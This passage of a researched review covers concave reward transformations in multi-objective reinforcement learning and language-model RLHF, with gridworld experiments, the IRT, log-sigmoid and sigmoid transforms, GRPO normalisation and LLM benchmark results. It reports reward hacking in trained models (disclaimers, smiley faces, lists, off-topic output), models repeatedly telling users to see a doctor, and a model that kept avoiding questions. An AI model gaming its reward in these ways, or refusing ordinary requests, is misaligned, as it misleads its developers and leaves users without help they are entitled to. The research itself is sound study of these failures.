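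Lexicographic rules have their own learning problems. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods lacked theoretical guarantees and sometimes never reached the goal. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, did prove that their algorithms converge for agents that maximise one reward and use the next only to choose among the policies that are best on the first.

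### Applying the curve to predictions

Smith and colleagues' agents learned a separate Q-value for each objective. A Q-value estimates the average total reward still to come if the agent takes a given action. The same researchers' workshop paper, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (2021), explains that they applied the curve to these Q-values when the agent chose an action. The agents learned from untransformed rewards, which avoids the problem with the Bellman equation.

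The agent is not risk-averse within an objective, because it averages over the possible outcomes before applying the curve. An even chance of losing 2 or nothing has the same Q-value as a certain loss of 1, namely −1, so both have a utility of −1.72 under ELA. If the agent applied the curve to each outcome before averaging, the gamble would have a utility of −3.19.

The curve also doesn't account for past rewards unless the designer includes them. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for causing damage and regains it by repairing the damage. Under SFELLA, avoiding the damage is worth 1.72, but repairing it afterward counts as a gain of 1 and is worth only 0.69. The researchers tried adding past rewards to the state in the bottle, box and door tasks, found no improvement, and left them out.

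### Bottles, boxes and doors

In the bottle tasks, an agent carries two bottles along a corridor of five tiles. It earns 25 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per step. If it carries both bottles at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one each time it crosses one of the three middle tiles. A dropped bottle subtracts 1 from the alignment score. In one version the agent can pick the bottle up again, and in the other the bottle breaks.

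In the Sokoban task, named after a puzzle game, the agent has to move a box that blocks its way. Pushing the box into a corner is quick but irreversible, while pushing it aside takes more steps. In the doors task, the agent can walk around two doors, go through them and leave them open, or go through and close them behind it. The researchers judged performance with a separate score, hidden from the agents, that subtracted 50 points for each bottle left on the ground, 25 for each wall touching the box at the end, and 10 for leaving a door open.

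Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. The table gives the average hidden score during training.

| Task | Plain sum | SEBA | ELA | SFELLA | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.48 | 1.43 | 4.08 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 28.71 | 16.35 | 27.99 | 27.09 |
| Doors | −0.47 | −0.48 | −9.33 | 4.38 | 3.87 |
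| Sokoban | −14.97 | −14.98 | 5.28 | −10.29 | 10.76 |

SFELLA learned faster than the threshold rule on three of the four tasks, but the difference was large only on the breakable bottles task. In that task, carrying both bottles at once brings a 27% chance of dropping one. Counting steps, that plan earns about 41.6 points for deliveries on average, while carrying one bottle at a time earns 36. An agent that adds its scores subtracts 0.27 for the risk and carries both. Under SFELLA, the logarithm shrinks the difference in delivery points to 0.14, less than the 0.31 it subtracts for the risk, so the agent makes two trips.

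The threshold rule leads to the same policy, but more slowly. Early in training, agents often act at random to explore, which makes every route to the goal look too risky to meet the alignment threshold. While an agent is below the threshold, its delivery points hardly affect its choices. In some repetitions, the threshold agent's delivery score stopped improving around episode 2,000 and caught up with SFELLA's only around episode 4,000.

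To test this explanation, the researchers rounded the scores before applying SFELLA, which turned the smooth curve into steps. With breakable bottles, rounding alignment scores to the nearest 0.01, 1 and 100 gave results of 6.61, 4.08 and 1.39. Coarser rounding therefore worsened the results, but the last result is weak evidence because rounding to the nearest 100 removes nearly all the information. With unbreakable bottles, coarser alignment scores slightly improved the results.

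SFELLA did badly in Sokoban, averaging 4.36 after training, while the threshold rule averaged 40, the best possible score. Agents that push the box into the corner score −4, so 4.36 is what 19 runs scoring 40 and 81 scoring −4 would average. The paper's abstract claims that SFELLA achieved the same optimal performance as the threshold rule after learning, but this is true only of the other three tasks. Smith and colleagues suggest that Sokoban may require an agent to get alignment right before it pursues the goal.

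SEBA scored slightly below a plain sum on every task. Its formula is meant for alignment scores that are never positive, but these tasks reward changes in alignment, so an agent gains a point for closing a door it has opened. The formula squares that point and reverses its sign, which turns the reward for closing the door into a penalty. The published tables omit LELA.

### Changing the units of reward

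The researchers expected SFELLA to handle changes in reward scale better than the threshold rule. They multiplied the alignment rewards in each task by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100, which gave 16 settings. By their count, SFELLA did better during training in five settings and worse in two, though their results table marks six as significantly better. They call the support for their prediction mixed.

Rescaling the performance rewards produced clearer differences. SFELLA did significantly better in 10 of those 16 settings, including all four with breakable bottles, and worse in five, three of them in Sokoban.

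The threshold rule depends on units too. When the researchers cut alignment rewards in the doors task to a tenth, the rule's final score fell from 43 to 25, matching the plain sum's, while SFELLA still scored 43. But SFELLA also failed when they made alignment rewards 100 times larger. It averaged −3.49 during training with breakable bottles, compared with 6.05 for the plain sum.

That last comparison weakens the case for concavity in these tasks. Multiplying the alignment rewards by 100 and adding them to the performance rewards gives a weighted sum with a high weight on alignment. After training, it scored 36 with breakable bottles, 43.62 with unbreakable ones, 43 in the doors task and 40 in Sokoban. It matched the threshold rule's original results almost exactly on all four tasks, and far exceeded SFELLA's original result in Sokoban. A designer who knows the right weight can therefore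 solve these tasks without a concave function. SFELLA's advantage is that it solved three of them without anyone tuning a weight or a threshold.

### Decision paralysis

An agent that judges each action by its lowest score on any objective may do nothing. The more objectives it has, the more likely every available action is to harm at least one of them. Suppose an action scores 5 on two objectives and −0.1 on a third, while inaction scores zero on all three. The lowest score for acting is −0.1, so a strict maximin agent does nothing. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis, and think it may explain why the threshold rule sometimes failed. An agent that had picked up two bottles could neither put one down nor accept the risk of carrying both.

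SFELLA makes paralysis less likely but doesn't prevent it. It gives the same action a total of 3.48, so the agent acts. If the score on the third objective is −2 instead, the total is −2.81 and the agent does nothing, although the untransformed scores sum to 8.

The researchers propose that an agent should ask a human for help when its curved function rejects an action that a plain sum would choose and it has no other usable plan. In the example, it would ask about the action that scores −2. If both functions reject every action, it does nothing without asking. They did not test this rule. How often the agent asks would depend on the units, because the two functions disagree more often when the numbers are larger. The comparison also assumes that inaction is harmless. An agent that looks after a patient can't treat doing nothing as zero on every objective.

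### Food, drink and gold

The experiment with food and drink tests balance more directly, because maximizing a plain sum of the two leads an agent to neglect one of them. The agent moves between a food tile and a drink tile with an empty tile between them. Each step on the food tile adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink. Each step on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food. The sum rises by 0.01 per step on the food tile and by 0.002 per step on the drink tile, so an agent maximizing it has no reason to leave the food tile, however little drink it has. To keep both supplies from falling, an agent must spend roughly five steps drinking for each step eating.

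Smith and colleagues found that the plain-sum agent settled on one resource, while the agents with concave functions alternated between food and drink. MORE spent 56.3% of its time on drink and 10.6% on food, and SFELLA spent 56.9% and 10.8%, a ratio of about 5.3 to 1 in both cases. In this task, the agents did keep a record of past rewards, with older ones counting for less.

The researchers then added a gold tile. Each step on it used as much drink as a step spent eating and as much food as a step spent drinking. Unlike food and drink, gold never ran down. When each step yielded 0.1 gold, both agents ignored the tile almost entirely. At 1.6 gold per step, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the tile and MORE spent 40. MORE visited it most when a step yielded between 0.2 and 0.4 gold, and less as the yield rose further.

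A simplified calculation explains the peak. Suppose each visit yields v gold and reduces utility by 0.1 through lost food and drink. With the exponential curve, the agent chooses the number of visits n that maximises 1 − e^(−nv) − 0.1n. Setting the marginal utility of a visit's gold equal to this loss gives n = ln(10v)/v. With the logarithm ln(1 + nv), the optimum is n = 10 − 1/v.

| Gold per visit | Visits, exponential curve | Visits, logarithm |
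|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| 1.6 | 1.7 | 9.4 |

Richer gold makes each visit more worthwhile, but the agent also needs fewer visits to have enough. Under the exponential curve, the second effect soon outweighs the first, and visits fall. Economists see the same pattern in people who work fewer hours when their wages rise. Under the logarithm, visits level off, much as SFELLA's did between 0.8 and 1.6. Smith and colleagues suspect that SFELLA's visits might also fall if gold became richer still, but this calculation doesn't predict that.

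Whether MORE's response is a fault depends on the designer's aim. An agent that gives less weight to an unusually large reward is less likely to neglect its other duties, but it also misses chances to do good at little sacrifice. Smith and colleagues prefer SFELLA because it collected far more gold for a small sacrifice. With the richest gold, however, its food and drink each fell by about 2 per 1,000 steps on average. Its record of past rewards fades by 1% a step, so old shortages drop out of the calculation. For an agent with real needs, even a small permanent deficit would eventually be fatal.

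SFELLA also crossed the empty tile less often than MORE when gold was available (27.6% of steps against 29.5%, at the lowest gold value). The researchers suggest that trying to stay balanced at every moment wastes time on switching, and that an agent can balance its needs better by tolerating a temporary shortage. Rolf later applied the exponential approach to curiosity in *Getting Priorities Right* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022), which treats exploration as one objective among several so that an agent doesn't neglect urgent needs in order to explore. Pihlakas built more demanding gridworld benchmarks in 2024 and 2025.

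### Combining several timescales

Recent work has made it easier to train agents with curved utility functions. In a doctoral dissertation, Ropke (2026) shows how to split a problem with several objectives into single-objective ones, so that standard algorithms can find the efficient trade-offs. Mertens and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Lucas Alegre and colleagues on agents that can solve some non-linear tasks optimally by changing the weights on their objectives at every step. A concave utility function similarly lowers an objective's weight as the agent's total for it rises.

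Mertens and colleagues argue that designers may need to apply curves at all three points at once. They imagine an employer who assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances over 30 days. A high dose on one day can poison a worker immediately, moderate doses can add up over a month, and small ones can do harm over years. Each worker's dose is the toxicity of the task multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random variation. The skills are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, and the toxicities are 70, 25 and 10.

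If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task, the daily dose is 17.5, below the 25 at which the daily utility curve falls most steeply. Over 30 days the dose adds up to 525, well above the 400 at which the monthly curve falls most steeply. The agent trained on per-step utility learned this kind of fixed assignment. The ESR agent rotated the workers and kept everyone near 400 a month, but sometimes exceeded 25 a day. The SER agent protected the two more skilled workers and exposed the third. When the daily, monthly and long-term utilities were multiplied together, the agent gave the third worker the most toxic task even more often.

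Mertens and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept. They ran only three training runs for each criterion, and they used a different algorithm for each, so the algorithms may account for some of the differences. They conclude that looking at all timescales together shows that the employer needs more workers or better protection.

The shape of their curve could also explain the sacrifice. Like prospect theory's value function, it is S-shaped and convex for the worst outcomes, so it can favour concentrating harm on one worker. Ignoring random variation, a worker with a skill of 0.2 who always does the most toxic task receives a dose of 1,680 a month. If the other two alternate between the remaining tasks, they receive about 131 and 210. The three workers' monthly utilities then total 1.97, compared with 1.92 for the assignment by skill. A squared penalty on each worker's monthly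 dose would instead favour the assignment by skill, which scores about −0.4 million, compared with about −2.9 million for the sacrifice.

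## Concave reward transformations in language model training

A gridworld designer can directly count outcomes such as dropped bottles and open doors, but developers of language models usually rely on reward models, whose scores only estimate what people prefer. Applying a concave function to these scores therefore affects both how the language model balances its objectives and how far it exploits errors in the estimates.

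With several reward models, each training update follows roughly these steps:

1. The language model writes a response to a prompt.
2. One reward model scores the response for helpfulness, and another scores it for harmlessness.
3. If the developer uses a transformation, it changes each score separately.
4. The training program adds the results, with weights if the developer has set any.
5. The program compares the total with what it expected for that prompt. It makes the response more likely if the total is higher and less likely if it is lower.

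Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting away from its starting version. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the model's responses. If training worked perfectly, each response would end up with a probability proportional to:

old probability × e^(u/c)

Here u is the total from step 4 and c is the strength of the drift penalty. When c is 1, a one-point lead over another response multiplies a response's relative probability by 2.7. Transforming a single reward with an increasing function therefore changes how much probability moves between responses without changing their ranking.

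### The Inada Reward Transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their curve for step 3 from economics. They wanted a reward in which high scores couldn't hide a dangerously low one. Their Inada Reward Transformation (IRT) of a score r is:

β × (r − τ), if r is at or below τ

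((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), if r is above τ

The threshold τ (tau) marks a satisfactory score, the penalty factor β sets the slope below it, and γ sets the curvature above it. The part above the threshold is a shifted version of the power family, so it becomes ln(r − τ + 1) when γ is 1. Both parts equal zero at the threshold, so the curve has no jump there.

In their main experiment, the researchers set τ at 0, β at 2 and γ at 1, and transformed only the harmlessness score. Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for each. Both total 2 before the transformation. After it, the harmful response totals 4 − 4 = 0 and the other totals 1 + 0.69 = 1.69.

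Despite its name, the function doesn't meet all the Inada conditions. Its slope falls towards zero as scores rise, as the conditions require. But the slope should also become infinite as a good runs out, and below the threshold it is always β. Two extra points of helpfulness therefore make up for one more point of harm, however harmful the response already is.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues used Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, as the language model and as the basis for the two reward models. They trained the reward models on half of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, in which people chose between two final replies. They then trained the language model on other prompts from the helpfulness data. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the trained model's responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum of the two rewards.

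The model trained with the transformation won 75% of the untied comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. On harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties, so it won about 34% of all comparisons and lost about 11%. On helpfulness, it won about 42% and lost 39%.

The plain-sum model had learned to add smiley faces, disclaimers and phrases such as "I hope this helps!". When asked what makes up a culture besides food, it praised the question and then wrote that it was not a doctor. The other model discussed community and belonging.

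### Curvature or a steeper penalty

The researchers also removed each half of the transformation in turn. In the next table, "preference" counts a tie as half a win, so a score of 50% means no difference from the plain sum.

| Transformation | Untied wins, harmlessness | Preference, harmlessness | Untied wins, helpfulness | Preference, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (β = 2, γ = 1) | 75% | 61% | 52% | 52% |
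| No curvature above threshold (β = 2, γ = 0) | 65% | 57% | 60% | 59% |
| No steeper penalty below threshold (β = 1, γ = 1) | 88% | 57% | 7% | 27% |

Removing the curvature made the model slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful. The researchers chose the complete version because it had the best average win rate on their validation data, but it led the version without curvature by only one percentage point. The version without curvature came first on average preference in the test data, at 58% against 56.5%.

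Removing the steeper penalty, by contrast, cut helpfulness sharply, because the model kept avoiding questions. In this comparison, the kink at the threshold therefore helped more than the gradual flattening above it. The kink is a crude form of diminishing returns, since the slope drops from 2 to 1 in a single step. With γ at 0, the function is two straight lines, which is closer to loss aversion around a reference point than to the smooth curves the Inada conditions describe.

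Even this conclusion is tentative, because the results vary in ways the formula doesn't explain. With β at 1 and γ at 0, the transformation only subtracts the constant threshold τ from each harmlessness score, so changing τ doesn't change the training objective. But on the validation data, models trained with τ at −10, −1 and 5 won 68%, 48% and 68% of untied harmlessness comparisons. Their preference scores for helpfulness were 50%, 61% and 51%. That 11-point spread is larger than the seven-point change in helpfulness from removing the curvature. The published standard errors of about one point reflect the number of test comparisons, not differences between training runs.

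The collapse in helpfulness is too large to dismiss as this kind of variation, but its direction is unexpected. Without the steeper penalty, the transformed reward gives the model no more incentive to be harmless than the plain sum does at any score, so it should make the model less evasive, if anything. The collapse also didn't recur at other thresholds, with helpfulness preference at 51% when τ was −1 and 57% when τ was 5.

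A steeper penalty sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. Without curvature and with τ at 0, raising β from 2 to 3 reduced harmlessness preference from 57% to 33%. In runs that transformed only the helpfulness reward, using a logarithm above a threshold of 0, raising β from 1 to 3 cut the model's win rate in untied helpfulness comparisons from 61% to 29%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge some sensitivity to these settings. Extra weight on harmlessness might account for part of the gain, but they didn't compare the transformation with a plain sum that weighted harmlessness more heavily.

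### Log-sigmoid rewards and "good on every property"

Wang and colleagues derived their curve from a definition of what training should achieve. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response. They then ask for a model that gives each response a probability proportional to:

old probability × (probability that the response is good)^(1/c)

This matches the earlier formula for perfect training if u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. In the Bradley-Terry model, that probability is the sigmoid of the gap between the two scores, so:

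u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the reference response's score. Well below the reference, the curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1. At the reference the slope is 0.5, and far above it the curve flattens towards a ceiling of zero.

Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With untransformed scores and c at 1, training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so training on untransformed scores can change their relative probability substantially because of what may be noise.

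Adding these logarithms multiplies the probabilities, as in the Cobb-Douglas form. If a response has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, the product is 81%. If a second response has chances of 45% and 99%, the product is about 45%. The untransformed scores have the same sum for both responses, but the log-sigmoid sum makes the first about 1.8 times as likely relative to the second.

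The product equals the probability that a response is good on both properties only if the two judgements are independent, given the prompt and response. Separate reward models can't show whether they are. If 60% of people consider a response helpful and 60% consider it harmless, independence implies that 36% consider it both, but the actual share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, again using Anthropic's dialogues. They compared it with the best of nine weighted sums, and counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-sigmoid sum did better at every level of drift. It also did better when they skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 responses from the starting model, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the training process.

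The reference level acts as a weight in this method. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that reward flatten sooner, which shifts effort to harmlessness. The reference also has to suit each prompt, because reward scores have no natural zero. When Wang and colleagues set the reference to zero for every prompt, the log-sigmoid did worse than the untransformed reward. IRT also uses one threshold for all prompts, which may contribute to its erratic results.

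### Reward hacking and bounded rewards

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward function instead of doing what its designers intended, for example by adding disclaimers or smiley faces. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on untransformed rewards overused lists when rewarded for helpfulness, and kept telling users to consult a doctor or therapist when rewarded for harmlessness. Applying a log-sigmoid transformation to the rewards reduced both behaviors.

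A reward curve that flattens at high scores reduces the incentive for reward hacking, because it shrinks the gain from raising an already high score. It can't correct a reward model that gives a bad response a moderately high score.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that rewards should be bounded, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), applies a sigmoid to the difference between the response's reward score and that of a reference response, σ(r − r_ref). The resulting reward is the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

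The table shows how much each function adds per point of a small improvement in the original score. The IRT settings are those of the main experiment, and the distance is measured from its threshold or from the reference score.

| Distance from threshold or reference | Plain score | IRT | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
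| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Like the value function in Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, the sigmoid is concave only above the reference and nearly flat far below it, so it gives little incentive to improve very bad responses. It can also reward inconsistency. A model whose responses are always two points below the reference gets an average reward of 0.12, while one that alternates between matching the reference and falling four points below it averages 0.26. Under the log-sigmoid, the consistent model gets the higher average reward, −2.13 against −2.36.

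Even so, the sigmoid prevented hacking better in Fu and colleagues' experiments. They trained Gemma2-2B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and used another language model to compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's. After one pass through the data, the model trained on untransformed rewards had a length-adjusted win rate of only 0.1% on a standard test. When a user asked for help with slides about computer chips in aerospace, a model trained this way wrote about "celestial gardens".

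On the same test, the log-sigmoid model won 47.6% and the PAR model 70.8%. The log-sigmoid thus prevented most of the collapse, but its reward kept rising while the quality of its responses fell. The weak drift penalty in this comparison may be one reason. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues reduced reward hacking by strengthening that penalty in training with untransformed rewards.

Limiting rewards may help mostly by making training more stable. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unreliable. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a newer algorithm without a critic. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, hacking still occurred, but PAR raised the final win rate from about 52% to 62%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the untransformed reward did slightly better, at 84% against 81%.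 PAR also did little to improve the best version of a model reached during training. Its main advantage was giving developers more time to stop training before quality declined.

### Normalising rewards within a group

GRPO can undo the effect of a designer's concave reward transformation. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. The algorithm adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response.

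*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two responses, the advantages depend only on which response has the higher total reward. They are about 0.71 and −0.71, however large the gap. Applying a concave function to each reward therefore matters only if it changes which response has the higher total.

Larger groups preserve relative distances within a group, but not differences between prompts. For example, if harmlessness is the only reward and three responses score −13, −12 and −11, IRT doubles these scores. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling, so the advantages are −1, 0 and 1. For three very safe responses that score 11, 12 and 13, IRT's logarithm shrinks the gaps to less than a tenth of their size, but after the division the advantages are still −1.01, 0.03 and 0.99. Training therefore gives about as much weight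 to making safe responses safer as to improving dangerous ones, which diminishing returns should prevent.

The curve has more effect when a group has scores on both sides of the threshold. Scores of −2, 0 and 2 would normally have advantages of −1, 0 and 1. IRT changes these to −1.13, 0.36 and 0.77, so training now encourages the middle response. With several rewards, the curve can also change how much each one contributes to the total.

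Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the training objective nonlinear in the model's success rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, study rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They show that if p is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, GRPO approximately maximises the average of 2 × arcsin(√p) over all questions. A simpler method, rejection sampling, trains only on the model's correct answers and approximately maximises the average of ln p. The table gives the marginal value of a higher success rate under each method.

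| Success rate | Average success rate | Rejection sampling, ln p | GRPO, 2 arcsin(√p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.0 | 10 |

Rejection sampling has diminishing returns at every success rate, while GRPO has them only up to 50%. Under GRPO, raising a success rate from 90% to 95% is worth about twice as much as raising it from 50% to 55%. That may suit a safety requirement that has to hold almost every time, but it results from GRPO's normalisation, not from a judgement about safety. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer either curve to the plain average. If the model could answer every question correctly, all three objectives would have the same best solution. They differ when improving on some questions means doing worse on others.

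### Normalising each reward separately

When a developer adds rewards before normalising, different combinations of rewards can produce the same advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first response earns nothing, the second gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. The scale of the rewards can also distort training. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a reward for the model's own certainty influenced training about ten times as much as a reward for agreement among its answers.

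Liu and colleagues at Nvidia normalise each reward within the group before adding them. A response that earns both rewards then gets 1.41, and one that earns a single reward gets 0.71. A final normalisation across many prompts keeps the scale steady. In tests of a small Qwen model's ability to call software tools, their method raised average accuracy from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

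*BalCapRL* (2026) explains that this method preserves differences between responses with equal totals, which GRPO discards. However, the method can remove more of the effect of a designer's curve than GRPO does. Suppose one response scores 5.01 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, and another scores 5.00 and 3. A plain sum favours the second, by 8.00 to 6.01. When each reward is normalised separately in this group of two, it contributes 0.71 to one response and −0.71 to the other, so the responses tie. They still tie after any increasing curve is applied to the harmlessness scores, even one chosen to make the difference of 0.01 negligible.

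*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that normalising rewards separately still weights them implicitly, and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other during training. Explicit weights don't reliably set priorities either, because a model's progress depends on how easily it can make an improvement as well as how much that improvement is worth. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to solve maths problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Length was much easier to learn than correctness. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points.

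Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better. The total reward is then 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a long correct one and 2 for a short correct one. This makes brevity a complement to correctness, while a correct answer keeps its value even if it is long. With separate normalisation, accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Lowering the weight on length also had a more predictable effect with the conditional reward, steadily increasing the share of overlong answers.

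## Tests of diminishing returns and trade-offs in language models

Language models learn from text in which people weigh competing needs, so they might balance several objectives even without being trained on a concave reward. Researchers have tested for this in simulations, where a model must manage several quantities over many steps, and in choice experiments borrowed from economics.

### Pihlakas's gridworld benchmarks

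In the November 2025 version of his benchmarks, Pihlakas places an agent on a map of 5 × 5 open tiles. In the homeostasis task, the agent earns points for eating but loses points when its food level is below or above a target range. Further tasks add drink, with its own target range, then gold coins, then silver coins. The coins have no target, and diminishing returns on them are optional. Other tasks involve dangerous tiles, predators, food that regrows, and a single food tile that two agents must share.

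A random agent and a set of handwritten rules give approximate lower and upper limits for the scores. Pihlakas also trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms for about a million steps, and repeated the training 100 times. He described each situation in text for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model played one episode of 400 steps with the rewards shown, then a test episode on a different map without seeing them. Its prompt still included the earlier steps, except in the two coin tasks, where the oldest steps were dropped because the record became too long.

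The table gives average test scores on maps that changed between episodes. DQN (deep Q-network) is one of the three algorithms, and the version shown did best with food and drink.

| Task | Random | DQN | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, more is always better | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food and predators | −3.8 | 19.0 | −67.3 | 18.2 |
| Food with a target range | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
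| Food and drink with target ranges | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Food, drink and gold | −177.3 | −174.8 | −169.1 | 16.7 |
| Food, drink, gold and silver | −176.5 | −173.5 | −167.6 | 16.8 |
| Shared food | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

GPT-4o-mini matched the handwritten rules when it only had to maximise food. When food had a target range, it did slightly worse than an agent moving at random, and the trained DQN agent did no better than random.

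These low scores seem to come from agents failing to eat or drink rather than from overeating. An agent that never ate or drank would get the same score on every map, and its score would be twice as negative with two needs as with one. GPT-4o-mini scored −92.75 with food alone and −185.50, exactly twice that, with food and drink. Two of the three versions of another algorithm, A2C, averaged exactly the same two scores when the map never changed. An agent that overate would have received different penalties for too much food and too little drink.

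The coin tasks are a weak test of diminishing returns. GPT-4o-mini beat the random agent there, but it could have done so by collecting coins while neglecting food and drink. The published totals also combine gold and silver, so they don't show whether the model balanced the two. Its best result relative to the trained agents was on shared food, where an agent earns points each time it lets the other agent eat.

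Pihlakas could afford only one trial of GPT-4o-mini per task. He has seen DQN agents do well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%, so a single trial can easily mislead. The study is also a single-author working paper with no scores for any 2026 model.

### Long runs in the text-only study

A model can fail on a grid because it can't find the food. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the map and had models answer with plain numbers. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in 10 runs of 100 steps on each of four tasks:

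- harvesting a crop that regrows faster if more of it is left standing
- keeping one quantity near a target despite random changes
- keeping two such quantities near their targets
- dividing up to 10 units per step between two objectives with diminishing returns

The models saw each reward separately and never a combined total. They also saw the full history of their actions and the results.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post about the study by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that both models largely succeeded when they had a single target. On the crop task, one model harvested too little and the other too much, but neither destroyed the crop. The serious failures occurred when there were two objectives.

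In the test with two targets, a model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed. Once a quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points per unit of distance. In one run, GPT-4o-mini managed the task for a while, but from step 67 it added five units at almost every step to a quantity already 31 above its target. By step 100 the excess was 131, so the model earned 5 points for consuming five more units and lost about 1,310 for the excess. In another run, the amounts it added kept growing, and at step 99 it added 325 units to a quantity already more than 10,000 above its target.

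In the diminishing-returns task, the totals for two objectives started at 110 and 120, and raising a total from T to T′ earned log(T′/T) points, in base 1.01. Imbalance between the totals was penalised. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted towards the first objective and from step 11 gave it all 10 units every time. At the last step those units earned 0.94 points, but would have earned 6.3 on the neglected objective. Over the whole run the model earned about 254 points from harvesting. Finishing with equal totals would have earned it about 337 and avoided most of the roughly 21,400 points it lost to the imbalance penalty.

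A hint in the prompt that balance is beneficial improved results considerably but didn't prevent every failure. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o-mini started with an even split, then gave the first objective 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 units in turn, and left it at 0 for the rest of the run. Other departures from an even split hardly mattered. Claude 3.5 Haiku once alternated between 5–5 and 6–4 splits and finished with totals of 659 and 571, which lowered its harvest points by less than 0.2%.

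In the published examples, runaway behaviour began as early as step 6 and as late as step 67. Some runs stayed on course to the end, but Pihlakas and colleagues report that a model that goes off course usually doesn't recover. They use the word "frequently" but give no failure rates, so readers can't tell what share of runs failed. They inspected the logs by hand because averages across runs hide failures that begin at different steps and affect different objectives. That is a good reason to look at individual runs, but they could still have counted the runs in which a model abandoned one objective.

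Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations for the failures but test none of them. Models may continue the pattern of their recent answers instead of following the instructions, or they may fall back on maximisation when they are uncertain. Training on plain sums of rewards may also have encouraged them to neglect objectives, in which case concave rewards would help. The countdown from 5 to 0 fits the first explanation best, and a model that copies its recent answers might fail whatever reward its developers used. A later abstract of *BioBlue* also favours the first explanation, but leaves open why the failures occur only with several objectives. The tasks don't require the history of past actions, so running them without it would help to show whether the first explanation is right.

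Models can also fail during long runs in richer simulations. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, in which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine. Every model had some runs that went wrong, and these failures had no clear link to how full the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) was.

Most of the BioBlue work took place at a hackathon in early 2025, and the February 2026 version of the paper still covers only the two original models. It therefore provides no evidence about how 2026 models would perform.

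### Consistency with a utility function

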